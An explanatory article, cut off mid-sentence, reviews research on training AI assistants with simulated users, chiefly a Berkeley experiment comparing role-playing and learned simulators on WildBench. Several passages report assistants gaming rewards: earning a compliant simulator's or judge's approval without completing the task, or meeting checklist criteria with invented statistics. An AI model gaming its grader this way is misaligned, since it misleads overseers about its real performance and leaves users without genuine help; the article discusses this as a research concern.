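# Does training an assistant on simulated conversations improve how it engages with people but not what it can do?

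## What is being claimed, and how assistants are trained on simulated conversations

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts as a language model, a program trained to predict text, and becomes an assistant through further training on conversations. Conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly train the model with a *user simulator* (or *simulated user*), a second language model that writes the person's side of the conversation.

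At UC Berkeley, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants with several user simulators for *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Training with the most realistic simulator made the assistant's answers clearer, more specific and more neutral, with no significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness. They concluded that this training "appears to improve how the assistant engages with the user" and has little effect on its problem-solving. How far that conclusion holds depends on what one means by engaging with a user and by solving a problem, since each phrase covers two things that can change independently.

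### The training loop

Each practice conversation starts from a goal that the simulator knows and the assistant does not, such as getting an email shortened. The goal is hidden because people seldom put everything they want into their first message, and an assistant that could read the goal would get no practice at finding it out. Suh and colleagues obtained their goals by having a language model summarize real conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used goals written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

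The simulator writes an opening message, the assistant replies, the simulator reacts, and the conversation continues until the simulator ends it or it reaches a length limit. Suh and colleagues set the limit at five messages from each side, which covers 91 percent of the real conversations in their source data. A language model called an *LLM judge* then reads the transcript and scores the assistant's answers against written criteria. In the Berkeley set-up, the judges also saw the hidden goal, so they could mark down a polished answer to the wrong question.

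The developer can now use the scored conversations to train the assistant in several ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* discards the low-scoring ones and trains the assistant to imitate, word by word, the assistant's side of the rest. *Preference optimization* uses pairs of replies to the same point in a conversation, and makes the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the assistant keeps producing new conversations, and each round of training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to get assistants to ask useful questions with versions of all three.

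Reinforcement learning does not require a simulator. In *single-turn training*, the assistant writes one reply to a fixed conversation history, which can come from real users, and receives a reward for that reply alone. In *multi-turn training*, the reward depends on the whole conversation or on what happens later in it. This difference matters most for clarifying questions, which may earn little reward on their own and help only after the user has answered. Projects assign rewards in different ways. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, for example, the assistant receives a reward at every turn of a simulated conversation, and in one variant the simulator provides the score, without a separate judge.

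### Role-playing and learned simulators

The easy way to simulate a user is to instruct an ordinary chat model to act like one. This is called a *role-playing simulator*. The instructions can be elaborate. Suh and colleagues, using instructions from earlier work, told the model that it is a human and not an AI, and that it should minimize effort, be vague at first, and make occasional mistakes. A *learned simulator* is a model fine-tuned on messages that real users wrote.

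The clearest demonstration of the difference is UserLM, a model that Naous, Laban and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and describe in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). They started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users, and kept 384,336 English ones after removing near-duplicates. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each user had wanted, leaving out the specifics. The researchers then trained a model to predict the *user's* next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the real user had left. Starting from a raw language model worked better than starting from one already trained as an assistant, which suggests that assistant habits are hard to train away.

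In an invented example, the user wants a cover letter for a job at a garden center. A chat model playing the user might begin, "Hi! I'm applying for a position at a local garden center and would love help writing a professional cover letter that highlights my customer service experience." A real person is more likely to type "cover letter for garden center job, never worked w plants tho". The second message is harder to answer well because the user doesn't say what experience they do have, or whether the letter should bring up the awkward fact that they have never worked with plants.

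Naous and colleagues measured several of these differences by comparing an 8-billion-parameter UserLM with GPT-4o playing the user and, where possible, with real people.

| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o playing a user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variety of wording across opening messages (%) | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 |
| Overlap between the user's words and the stated goal (%) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
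| AI-text detector's confidence that a human wrote the message (%) | 90.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (F1, out of 100) | n/a | 63.5 | 1.4 |
| Staying in the user's role under pressure (%) | n/a | 94.0 | 38.9 |
| Sticking to the goal when offered something else (%) | n/a | 94.7 | 71.0 |

(F1 combines how many of a simulator's endings were right with how many of the real endings it caught.)

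One test measures whether a model playing the user stays in that role. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o gave an answer in about six conversations out of ten, going back to acting as the assistant. Better prompting might help somewhat, but the prompt already told GPT-4o to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make some typos. The smaller GPT-4o-mini stayed in role 80 percent of the time, so the stronger chat model was not the better simulated user.

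These models are old, but newer ones play users with some of the same faults. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, reports that GPT-5.1, instructed to play the customer, restated earlier constraints when the agent asked for final confirmation. This can rescue an agent that had lost track of them. Qwen3-32B, also instructed to play the customer, simply confirmed. So role-playing simulators differ, and a more capable one may make the agent's task easier.

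Learned simulators behave more like people than role-playing simulators do, but they still differ from people. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google experiment in which shoppers talked to either a helpful clothing recommender or a deliberately bad one. A role-playing simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad recommender. A simulator trained only on conversations with the good recommender showed frustration with the bad one, roughly as the human shoppers did. But a classifier that the team trained to tell human from simulated conversations still picked out nearly all the simulated ones, partly because even the best simulators wrote with flawless grammar and took turns too predictably.

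Earlier work trained assistants with role-playing user simulators, which need no human data. More recently, the Berkeley study used learned simulators for training, and *MIMESIS* (2026) did the same for agents that carry out tasks.

### Two meanings of engagement

When Suh and colleagues write that training improves how the assistant "engages", they mean how clearly, neutrally and specifically it answers. Its *manner of engagement* includes these qualities and whether it asks questions. Companies that run consumer products tend to use "engagement" for what their customers do, so *user engagement* covers people rating a conversation as engaging, continuing it, or coming back the next day.

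It is easy to confuse how engaging people find an assistant with how much they would use it. One participant in the Berkeley study described the assistant that had practiced with the learned simulator as "more engaged in the conversation", and Suh and colleagues describe its outputs as "perceived as more engaging". These remarks are some evidence of how people experienced the assistant, but very little evidence of whether they would use it more. The researchers paid participants to complete at least five turns, so the length of the conversations is almost no evidence of whether people would have stayed by choice. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone came back.

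The two also need not always rise together. An assistant that fully settles a question in its first reply may well shorten the conversation. One that ends every reply with a teaser might lengthen it without being any clearer, and one that asks more questions will lengthen it almost by definition.

### Solving a problem and finishing a conversation

"What an assistant can do" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose someone writes, "Dinner came to $180 and there were five of us. With a 20 percent tip, what does each person owe?" The assistant adds the tip to get $216, divides by five and answers $43.20. The arithmetic is correct, but the user forgot to mention that it was one guest's birthday and the other four were covering that guest's share, so each of the four owes $54. Practically any current model would have got this right if the message had included that detail.

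*Underlying capability* is how often a model solves fully stated problems with checkable answers. *Conversational task success* is how often a conversation ends in a correct result when the user's first request leaves out needed information. The dinner-bill assistant has the underlying capability but fails in the conversation, where it could have succeeded by asking whether everyone was paying. Asking is part of how it engages with people, so the split in the Berkeley conclusion is less clean than it sounds. A change in how an assistant engages can produce more correct answers without any improvement in its arithmetic.

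Naous and colleagues measured how much the simulated user affects an assistant's success rate. They took 65 tasks, a mix of math word problems and short Python programs, and simulated ten conversations on each with GPT-4o as the assistant. A conversation counted as a success if any solution the assistant offered was correct. The success rate was 74.6 percent when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. The assistant was the same model in both cases, so its underlying capability cannot have changed.

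Part of the 17-point gap, however, reflects missing information rather than the assistant coping badly with realistic people. Every piece of information in the math problems was necessary to solve them, and UserLM-8b revealed about 77 percent of the pieces on average, against 97 percent when GPT-4o played the user. The assistant could therefore solve some of the problems only by guessing what was missing. Most of the gap comes from the math problems, where success fell from 85 to 46 percent; on the programming tasks it fell only from 70 to 63. The researchers also discarded any UserLM message of more than 25 words, because long messages tended to give the whole problem away, and prevented UserLM from ending the conversation. Both choices suit an experiment on incomplete requests, but they make 57.4 percent a poor estimate of how well GPT-4o does as an assistant to the public.

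Tests of customer-service agents measure conversational success more concretely. In τ-bench, the test that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines, a simulated customer asks an agent for something like a flight change or a return. The agent has tools for looking things up and making changes. Afterwards, a program compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one, and the agent fails if it made the wrong change, however pleasant it was to the customer.

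### Who trains this way

Several laboratories describe simulated users in their technical reports. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot generated conversations between tool-using agents and simulated users with distinct styles and preferences, while another program simulated the tools. An LLM judge checked each conversation against the success criteria for its task, and only those that met the criteria were used for supervised fine-tuning, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from Meituan, also describes controls on how willing the simulated user is to talk and how much information it discloses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a six-stage synthetic pipeline for conversational tool use that includes user simulation. The practice may not be universal, since *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), on a small NVIDIA model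 for voice assistants and game characters, mentions simulated users only for its tests.

That last report describes a result opposite to the Berkeley finding. NVIDIA's engineers tried supervised fine-tuning on data from a variety of other models before reinforcement learning. The combination improved the model's use of tools over several turns more than reinforcement learning alone did, but the fine-tuning damaged its conversational qualities and made it wordier, so they left that stage out. Although the report does not present this as a test of simulated users, it shows that competence can improve while manner gets worse.

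The laboratories also have a different training goal from Suh and colleagues. The Berkeley simulators chat about anything, and the judges grade how helpful the replies are. Moonshot, Meituan and NVIDIA use simulated users to teach tool use, and Moonshot's judge passes a conversation only if the agent meets the task's success criteria. Moonshot says the resulting data, supplemented with real code execution for programming tasks, significantly improved tool use. If that is right, simulated conversations can improve how well an assistant completes tasks, at least when the training rewards completing them.

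## The controlled experiment in which only the simulated user changed

Laboratories that add simulated users to training usually also change other things, such as the data, the reward or the base model, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from the simulated user. Suh and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same assistant several times with the same procedure, changing only the model that played the user.

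### Four versions of the user

All four main simulators start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. Three are that model instructed to play a user ("RP", for role-playing). The fourth is the same model after supervised fine-tuning ("SFT") on what real users wrote in WildChat.

| Simulator | First message | Later messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPuser1 | Written by the chat model from the hidden goal | Chat model playing a vague, low-effort user |
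| RPuser2 | Real message from WildChat | Same as RPuser1 |
| RPuser3 | Real message from WildChat | Chat model playing a randomly chosen persona |
| SFTuser | Real message from WildChat | Model fine-tuned on WildChat users |

One of RPuser3's personas is in a hurry, writes a few words at a time and may answer a clarifying question with "just guess". Another mistypes about one word in five. A third asks side questions that no chatbot could answer, such as what a colleague would think of the plan.

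For SFTuser, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 268,636 English conversations. They put each person's conversations entirely in either the training data or the test data, so the simulator could not do well on the test data by remembering individuals. They mostly followed the UserLM recipe of Naous and colleagues, but started from a chat model instead of a raw language model, so SFTuser may not be the best learned simulator possible at that size.

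Comparing RPuser1 with RPuser2 shows the effect of a real opening message, and comparing RPuser2 with RPuser3 shows the effect of varied personas. The most useful comparison is between RPuser2 and SFTuser. Both open with real messages and come from the same 14B model, so they differ in how the user follows up. They differ in more than realism, though. For example, unlike SFTuser, the role-playing simulators write out a private thought before each message.

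### How the assistants trained

The main assistant is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024 with 3 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

At each training step, they took 64 starting points from WildChat and had the assistant hold five separate conversations from each one, 320 in total. Two judge models, Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct and a 32B Qwen model, scored the assistant's replies from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compared the five conversations that shared a starting point. In its standard form it gives each conversation an *advantage*:

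advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose five conversations about the same cover letter score 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 7.4, so the last two have positive advantages, and the update makes the assistant's replies in them more likely and its replies in the other three less likely. A small penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

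When the researchers used RPuser3, they gave all five conversations in a group the same persona, because the assistant learns from comparisons within a group. Otherwise, a conversation with the impatient user might score lower than one with the default user just because the impatient user is harder to please, and the assistant would learn from that chance difference.

A full run takes about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 simulated conversations, and about three days on eight A100 graphics processors. Every run within a comparison uses the same starting assistant, judges, scoring instructions, algorithm and training settings, so any difference between the resulting assistants comes from either the simulator or chance.

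Chance is harder to rule out than the paper's narrow confidence intervals might suggest. Suh and colleagues count 16 training runs across eight simulators and two assistant sizes, so each combination got one run. Reinforcement learning can give somewhat different results when repeated with a different random seed, and the intervals reflect uncertainty about the test questions but not this variation. The 1.5B experiment is therefore valuable as a repeat of the whole comparison, though a few more repeats would have helped.

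### Results on WildBench

The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. In each task, the assistant gets a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes one reply. Each task has its own checklist, with an average of 11.4 yes-or-no criteria. One criterion is whether every tweet is 250–280 characters long, and another is whether an essay has the paragraph structure the user requested.

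Three judge models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) vote on each criterion, and a reply that only partly meets a criterion fails it. None of the three was used in training. An assistant may learn to get high scores from the judges used in training without giving better answers, and new judges are less likely to reward the same tricks. New judges only partly solve this problem, because language models share some biases, such as favoring long answers.

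The checklist satisfaction rate is the share of all these criteria that the assistant's replies meet. The win rate compares each trained assistant with the original one on the same tasks, counting a tie as half a win.

| Simulator used in training | 3B: satisfaction (%) | 3B: win rate (%) | 1.5B: satisfaction (%) | 1.5B: win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original assistant) | 51.1 | n/a | 33.5 | n/a |
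| RPuser1 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 36.1 | 54.9 |
| RPuser2 | 56.6 | 59.9 | 37.8 | 57.9 |
| RPuser3 | 57.7 | 61.3 | 39.1 | 60.2 |
| SFTuser | 61.5 | 68.4 | 42.9 | 67.0 |

Training with SFTuser raised the number of criteria the 3B assistant met from about 5.8 to 7.0 out of 11.4. That gain of roughly one criterion per conversation is enough to win about two comparisons in three, but almost four in ten criteria remain unmet. The 1.5B assistant gained a similar amount but still did worse after training than the 3B assistant had done before any training, so on this test the choice of simulator matters, but less than doubling the size of the assistant.

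The simulators rank in the same order at both assistant sizes, which is good evidence that the ranking isn't a fluke of one run. The fully role-played simulator adds 2.5 points for the 3B assistant and 2.6 for the 1.5B assistant. Real opening messages add 3.0 and 1.7, personas add 1.1 and 1.3, and going from RPuser2 to SFTuser adds 4.9 and 5.1. So about half of the total gain depends on realistic follow-up messages, and the personas contribute little. In direct comparisons, the 1.5B assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them 52.2 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error.

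The satisfaction rates have margins of error of about one point. That is close to the margin from treating every checklist item as independent, which understates the error because a bad reply tends to fail several items together. The win rates' margins, just under three points, are more reliable because each conversation counts once. Even RPuser1's 55.4 percent is therefore a detectable improvement over the original assistant, and SFTuser's lead over the other simulators is much too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

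A more serious worry is that WildBench and SFTuser draw on the same population. WildBench consists of conversations from WildChat's free chatbot, and SFTuser imitates the people who used it. An assistant trained with SFTuser has therefore practiced with the habits of these users, and some of its advantage might disappear with other users. The overlap can't fully explain the advantage, because people the researchers recruited separately for writing tasks also preferred the SFTuser-trained assistant, with a win rate of 58 percent over the original.

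WildBench may also understate how useful it is to train an assistant to manage a conversation well over several turns. The assistant writes only one reply to a conversation that has already happened, so if it asks a clarifying question, it never gets an answer it could use to improve its help.

### Bigger simulators, and better ones

Suh and colleagues found no statistically significant gain from using a more capable chat model to play the user. They gave RPuser3's instructions to two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The resulting 3B assistants satisfied 57.5 and 59.2 percent of the criteria, against 57.7 percent with the older 14B model. They suspect that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without writing any more like a person.

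Learned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that scored 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent. Even the smallest produced a better assistant than Qwen3-32B playing a role did. This is probably the paper's most practical result for a developer with a limited budget.

The claim that size helps learned simulators but not role-playing ones is a bit less secure. Going from 7B to 14B added only 0.8 points among the learned simulators, so the claim depends heavily on one run with the 32B simulator. Going from 14B to 32B within the Qwen3 family did add 1.7 points for role-playing, compared with 3.3 for the learned simulators, so the difference looks more like one of degree.

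Suh and colleagues' explanation is that a larger model learns to imitate users more closely. They support it with *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the words that real users wrote (lower is better). After fine-tuning, perplexity was 4.85 for the 7B simulator, 4.22 for the 14B and 4.01 for the 32B. But most of this improvement came between 7B and 14B, and the assistant trained with the 14B simulator was barely better than the one trained with the 7B. Either perplexity is only a rough guide to a simulator's value for training, or some of the differences between the assistants are noise.

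*Not Every User Says It All* describes a similar exploratory test with customer-service agents, using OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters as the simulated customers. After four passes through the training data, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes this pattern was gone, and the agent trained with the larger simulator was ahead by an average of 1.5 points, well within the noise. With 34 test tasks and one training run per simulator, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from a larger simulator. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a larger simulator fixes the problem.

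If a simulator's size is a poor guide, a developer might instead measure how closely it resembles real users. Suh and colleagues compared nine such measures with the results of training. Some ranked the simulators in about the same order as the training results. These included message length, how close a message is in meaning to what the real user wrote next, and whether the simulator ends the conversation when the person did. Average word length and capitalization did not produce that order. With so few simulators, a measure could also match the order by chance.

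*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with such measures. Zhou and colleagues introduced ten kinds of fault into a simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favor a particular agent, and checked whether four published evaluation methods gave the faulty version lower scores. No method detected more than six of the ten faults, and some combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. The study covers simulators used to test agents, and a fault that ruins a test might do less damage in training. But the result supports the Berkeley approach of judging a simulator by the assistants trained with it. That approach is slow and expensive, but a simulator with such faults is unlikely to score well on it.

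### Testing the assistants with unfamiliar users

Earlier projects often tested an assistant with the same simulator that had trained it, which can be misleading. In the Berkeley data, when each assistant talks to the simulator that trained it, the average scores (rescaled to 0–100) are 88.5 for RPuser1, 86.8 for RPuser2, 83.8 for RPuser3 and 82.5 for SFTuser. This is the reverse of their order on WildBench.

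The main reason is that some simulated users are easier to help than others. *MIMESIS* reports that on τ-bench, the customer-service test, an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6 percent of real users, but with between 82 and 85 percent when any of three leading chat models played the customer. An assistant trained and then graded with an easy customer will get a high score whether or not it has learned much.

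A fair comparison requires giving every assistant the same user. Suh and colleagues paired each 3B assistant with each simulator, and added SFTuser2, a learned simulator that none of the assistants had encountered. They fine-tuned it on a separate set of WildChat conversations, most of them with newer ChatGPT models.

| User in the test | Original assistant | Trained with RPuser1 | Trained with RPuser2 | Trained with RPuser3 | Trained with SFTuser |
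| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RPuser1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| RPuser2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| RPuser3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| SFTuser | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| SFTuser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only numbers within the same row are comparable. In the first row, all the trained assistants score about the same, so a developer who tested with RPuser1 would conclude that the simulator hardly matters. In the last row, the SFTuser-trained assistant leads the next best by 82.8 to 76.8. It also leads in all the other rows, so it beats the role-play-trained assistants even when tested with the simulators they trained with.

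The RPuser1-trained assistant beats the original by 20 points with RPuser1 and by about 12 with SFTuser2, so it keeps more than half of its gain with an unfamiliar and more realistic user. The SFTuser-trained assistant keeps all of its gain. Suh and colleagues conclude that assistants trained with role-playing simulators "fail to generalize", which is stronger than the table supports. But a 12-point gain on this scale may not matter much to people. In the user study, participants chose the RPuser1-trained assistant over the original only about half the time.

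An assistant can do well with one simulator without becoming more useful. For instance, a chat model playing the user may go along with the assistant's mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can exploit this, so that the assistant earns the simulator's approval without completing the task. In the Berkeley set-up, the judges assign the score, so winning over the simulator brings no direct reward. But a simulated user who accepts everything still gives the assistant no practice at recovering from a bad answer.

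Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, trace the problem to a lack of variety. A chat model playing the user tends to react in one typical way, and the model in training settles on a narrow strategy suited to that reaction. They tried two remedies. The first has the simulator list a range of possible replies and then picks from them. The second trains the assistant with a population of simulators that also keep learning. Across tests of persuasion, customer service and cooperative work, the first improved success with unfamiliar partners by up to 9 percent over training with a single simulator, and the second by up to 14 percent. A study with people showed similar gains.

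This helps explain why SFTuser works well for training assistants even though it is also a single, unchanging model. It was trained on messages from many different people, so its own messages probably vary more than those of a chat model following one set of instructions. Yu and colleagues' remedies suggest that variety can help even without fine-tuning on human messages. In the Berkeley study, however, using personas to add variety worked much less well than using the learned simulator.

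Suh and colleagues also compared the SFTuser-trained and RPuser2-trained assistants turn by turn. When RPuser2 played the user, the gap between their scores stayed about the same throughout the conversation. When SFTuser played the user, both assistants' scores fell in later turns, and the RPuser2-trained assistant's fell much faster. This is probably because RPuser2's follow-ups are orderly and cooperative, so the fifth message is hardly more difficult than the second. A realistic user may respond to a poor answer with something short and confusing, which makes another poor answer more likely, and an assistant not trained on such messages falls further behind each time.

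### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers at Google and Georgia Tech came closest to replicating the Berkeley experiment in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. They trained the same 1.5B assistant with the same algorithm and followed the Berkeley procedure for testing on WildBench. Each conversation again began with a real message, and some runs used an ordinary simulator and a separate judge, as the Berkeley runs did.

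| 1.5B assistant, satisfaction on WildBench (%) | Berkeley | Google and Georgia Tech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33.5 | 28.8 |
| Trained with a role-playing simulator | 37.8 | 39.8 |
| Trained with a learned simulator | 42.9 | 40.6 |

(The Berkeley figure for role-playing is RPuser2, the nearest equivalent. The two teams used different judges for the test, so their absolute scores aren't comparable.)

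Both teams found that training with simulated users helps a lot, but their results differ on how much realism adds. The learned simulator's advantage was 5.1 points at Berkeley and 0.8 points in the newer study, a gain small enough to be noise. The newer paper describes its findings as consistent with the Berkeley ones, but only the direction of the effect matches.

Some differences between the two set-ups might explain this. The newer study's conversations lasted three turns, so the simulator wrote at most two messages, and the Berkeley results suggest that the gap between assistants grows as the conversation goes on. The newer study also used simulators with 4 billion parameters rather than 14 billion, and learned simulators may work best when they are large. It used a different judge as well. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

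When the Google team replaced its 14B training judge with a 3B one, satisfaction fell from 39.8 to 32.5 percent with the role-playing simulator, and from 41.1 to 34.8 percent with the team's own learned simulator. In this set-up, the quality of the grading made several times as much difference as the realism of the simulated user. That fits with another Berkeley result, in which an assistant trained with the same judges but no simulated user did about as well on WildBench as the SFTuser-trained one. Much of the improvement on WildBench may come from training with a good grader, regardless of the simulated user.

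Evidence from a rather different setting favors the Berkeley conclusion. *MIMESIS*, a paper mostly by Meta researchers, used the same algorithm to train two agents, one with the paper's own 9B learned simulator and the other with GPT-5.5 playing the user. Both agents were then tested in eight task environments with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The agent trained with the learned simulator scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. GPT-5.5 is a far more capable model than the 9B simulator, so this is strong evidence that a good assistant does not necessarily make a good simulated user for training.

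This comparison is less controlled than the Berkeley one because the learned simulator was also trained in 13 specific behaviors, such as keeping criteria hidden or gradually changing its demands. These behaviors may have made it useful for training for reasons other than realism. The result also concerns task performance rather than how helpful a reply seems to a judge, so a better simulated user may improve more than the assistant's manner. The researchers did not test the two agents with real people.

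### How far the findings reach

The assistants in the Berkeley study date from 2024 and have 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, which makes them tiny and old by late 2026. They leave a lot of room for improvement. A leading model may already handle vague or careless users well enough that practice with SFTuser would add little, or it may learn more from each conversation. The study doesn't show which. It also covers only English, and the researchers leave open whether the findings hold in other languages.

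It also covers only general chat. Suh and colleagues point out that SFTuser can't simply be used in a test like τ-bench, where a simulated customer has to follow thousands of words of instructions about the available actions. SFTuser has learned to work from a short goal and the conversation so far. People also talk differently when asking for a refund than when asking for a poem. Training a simulator for tests like τ-bench would require recordings of people dealing with that kind of agent, which are much scarcer than chat logs.

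Another problem, which gets worse as training goes on, is that SFTuser learned how people respond to the ChatGPT models of a few years ago. As the assistant changes, it may begin to write things those models never wrote, and the simulator has no examples of how a person would react to them. The simulator may then respond unrealistically, and the assistant may learn to take advantage of that. The researchers limited this somewhat by opening conversations with real messages and stopping them after five turns.

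They suggest going further by starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a turn or two. But an assistant trained on such short conversations might never learn to ask clarifying questions. Another option is to release the improved assistant, record how people talk to it and retrain the simulator on those recordings, but this requires some of the data collection that simulated users are meant to avoid.

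## What the checklist breakdown shows about clarity, neutrality, numbers and code

Training with SFTuser raised the share of WildBench criteria that the 3B assistant met from 51.1 to 61.5 percent. This figure averages 11,667 varied criteria, from whether an essay is poetic enough to whether a program defines its memory segments properly. Breaking the average down by type of task, and then by the quality each criterion tests, leads to the conclusion that such training changes an assistant's manner but hardly affects its problem-solving.

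### Results by type of task

Suh and colleagues compared the SFTuser-trained assistant with the RPuser1-trained one in each of WildBench's 12 task categories. The SFTuser-trained assistant led by 7.9 points overall, and by more in creative writing (12.9), role playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). In mathematics and in coding and debugging, the difference was not statistically significant.

Their explanation is that mathematics and coding tasks tend to have a correct answer, so problem-solving ability decides most of the criteria. In open-ended tasks, they argue, an assistant does well by adapting to what the user wants as the conversation goes on, and the training rewards this. The explanation for mathematics and coding is plausible. The explanation for open-ended tasks fits WildBench less well, because most of the test's tasks have no more than two turns, which often leaves little conversation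 to adapt to (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *WildBench*, the paper that introduced the test).

A simpler explanation is that the SFTuser-trained assistant's replies contain more of what the user asked for. In one WildBench task, the user wants a beautiful and poetic essay on the G20 summit, with more than 1,200 words, a lot of data and some references to ancient Indian history. An assistant can meet more of the checklist, which covers each of these requests, by writing a fuller essay without knowing anything new. It might even meet the criterion about data with invented statistics, since the criterion requires a significant amount of data but doesn't require the figures to be right.

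The comparison by task type is between two trained assistants, so it can't show whether training changed how well they do mathematics. If both had improved or worsened by the same amount, the gap between them would still be zero. The mathematics result shows only that changing the simulator made no detectable difference. Some of the gap in creative writing may come from the opening messages, because RPuser1 writes its own while SFTuser starts from real ones.

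### Results by quality

Suh and colleagues compared the trained assistant with the untrained one on nine qualities, and they single out six in their discussion.

| Quality | A criterion that counts toward it | Change after training with SFTuser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutrality and cultural sensitivity | Is the assessment of a company's culture balanced? | Among the three largest gains |
| Specificity and detail | Does the reply give examples or analogies? | Among the three largest gains |
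| Response clarity | Does the reply identify a team's main successes and challenges? | Among the three largest gains |
| Numerical accuracy | Does the sequence start with 1 and 2? | Not significant |
| Code correctness | Does the program define its data and code segments properly? | Not significant |
| Length and format adherence | Is every tweet 250–280 characters long? | Not significant |

The paper shows the size of each change only in a bar chart and gives no numbers in the text. The other three qualities are anticipating limitations, producing layouts and charts, and citing sources accurately.

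The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator improved significantly only in clarity. It's unclear which simulator this was, because Suh and colleagues call it RPuser1 in the chart's caption but RPuser2 in the discussion and appendix. The ambiguity matters a little, since training with RPuser1 added 2.5 points overall and training with RPuser2 added 5.5, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the SFTuser-trained assistant and the untrained one.

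There is less evidence for the breakdown than for the ranking of simulators. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the 1.5B assistant, they reported only the overall results, so the split between qualities comes from a single training run. They also gave no breakdown for the assistant trained with the same judges but no simulated user, which met 61.0 percent of the criteria. If that assistant improved in only the same qualities, the split would have more to do with the judges than with simulated users.

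### Sorting 11,667 criteria into nine qualities

WildBench's criteria have no labels for clarity or accuracy, so the researchers had to create them. This is hard because each criterion uses the vocabulary of its own task. One, for example, is whether the reply acknowledges that the user disliked all the TV shows except the one about Martian Manhunter, a comic-book hero. Sorting by wording would group it with other criteria about television.

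The researchers therefore had GPT-5 mini rewrite every criterion in general terms. The Martian Manhunter criterion became something like "the reply acknowledges an exception that the user specified". An embedding model then turned each criterion into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings got similar numbers. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a clustering algorithm, which identified dense groups of at least 100 criteria and left the rest ungrouped. GPT-5 mini named the groups and arranged them into broader qualities.

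Some of the resulting groups split one quality in two, and others merged two different qualities. So the researchers picked nine qualities by hand and defined each one. They then used a GPT-5 model to label whether each original criterion *primarily* tests each quality. The groups only suggested which qualities to use, and the final sorting depends on the definitions and how the model interpreted them.

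A criterion can count toward several qualities, and a substantial fraction count toward none. An assistant's score for a quality is then simply

satisfaction rate for a quality = criteria of that quality that the assistant meets ÷ all criteria of that quality

The models that sorted the criteria never saw the assistants' answers, so they could not have moved a criterion to a different quality because one assistant happened to pass it. But a different set of nine qualities might have given different results, and the many criteria that fit none of the nine used here also contribute to the overall gain.

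### Whether the labels fit the criteria

The paper gives two example criteria for each quality, and several don't fit the quality they are listed under. Under numerical accuracy, one requires the reply to break down a cost estimate by component, such as processor, memory and storage, so a reply with wildly wrong prices could pass. The other requires a sequence to start with 1 and 2, which has a right answer but takes no calculation. Under code correctness, one requires the reply to include all the necessary snippets and explanations for converting a shader (a small graphics program), which mainly tests completeness.

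Both examples under clarity are about content. One is whether the reply discusses specific practices in a method of teaching urban design, and the other is the criterion about a team's successes and challenges. Either could equally count as specificity and detail. Eighteen examples are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong, but the researchers presumably chose them as good illustrations, so the rest are unlikely to fit their labels much better.

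Because of the poor labels, the gains in clarity and specificity may largely be one gain, in how much of the requested content the reply covers. Poor labels don't explain the flat results as easily. If training made answers fuller, criteria like the cost breakdown should have become easier to pass and raised the numerical accuracy score. If the score stayed flat anyway, the criteria that really test calculation may not have improved, or may even have got slightly worse. The group may also be too small to show a change.

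Another problem is that the judges get no answer key and nobody runs the code. They can easily see that an explanation is missing, but they may not notice that a program fails on its last input.

Such mistakes make real differences look smaller. Suppose the judges pass a share *h* of the replies that truly meet a criterion and a share *f* of those that don't, and that these shares are the same for both assistants. Then

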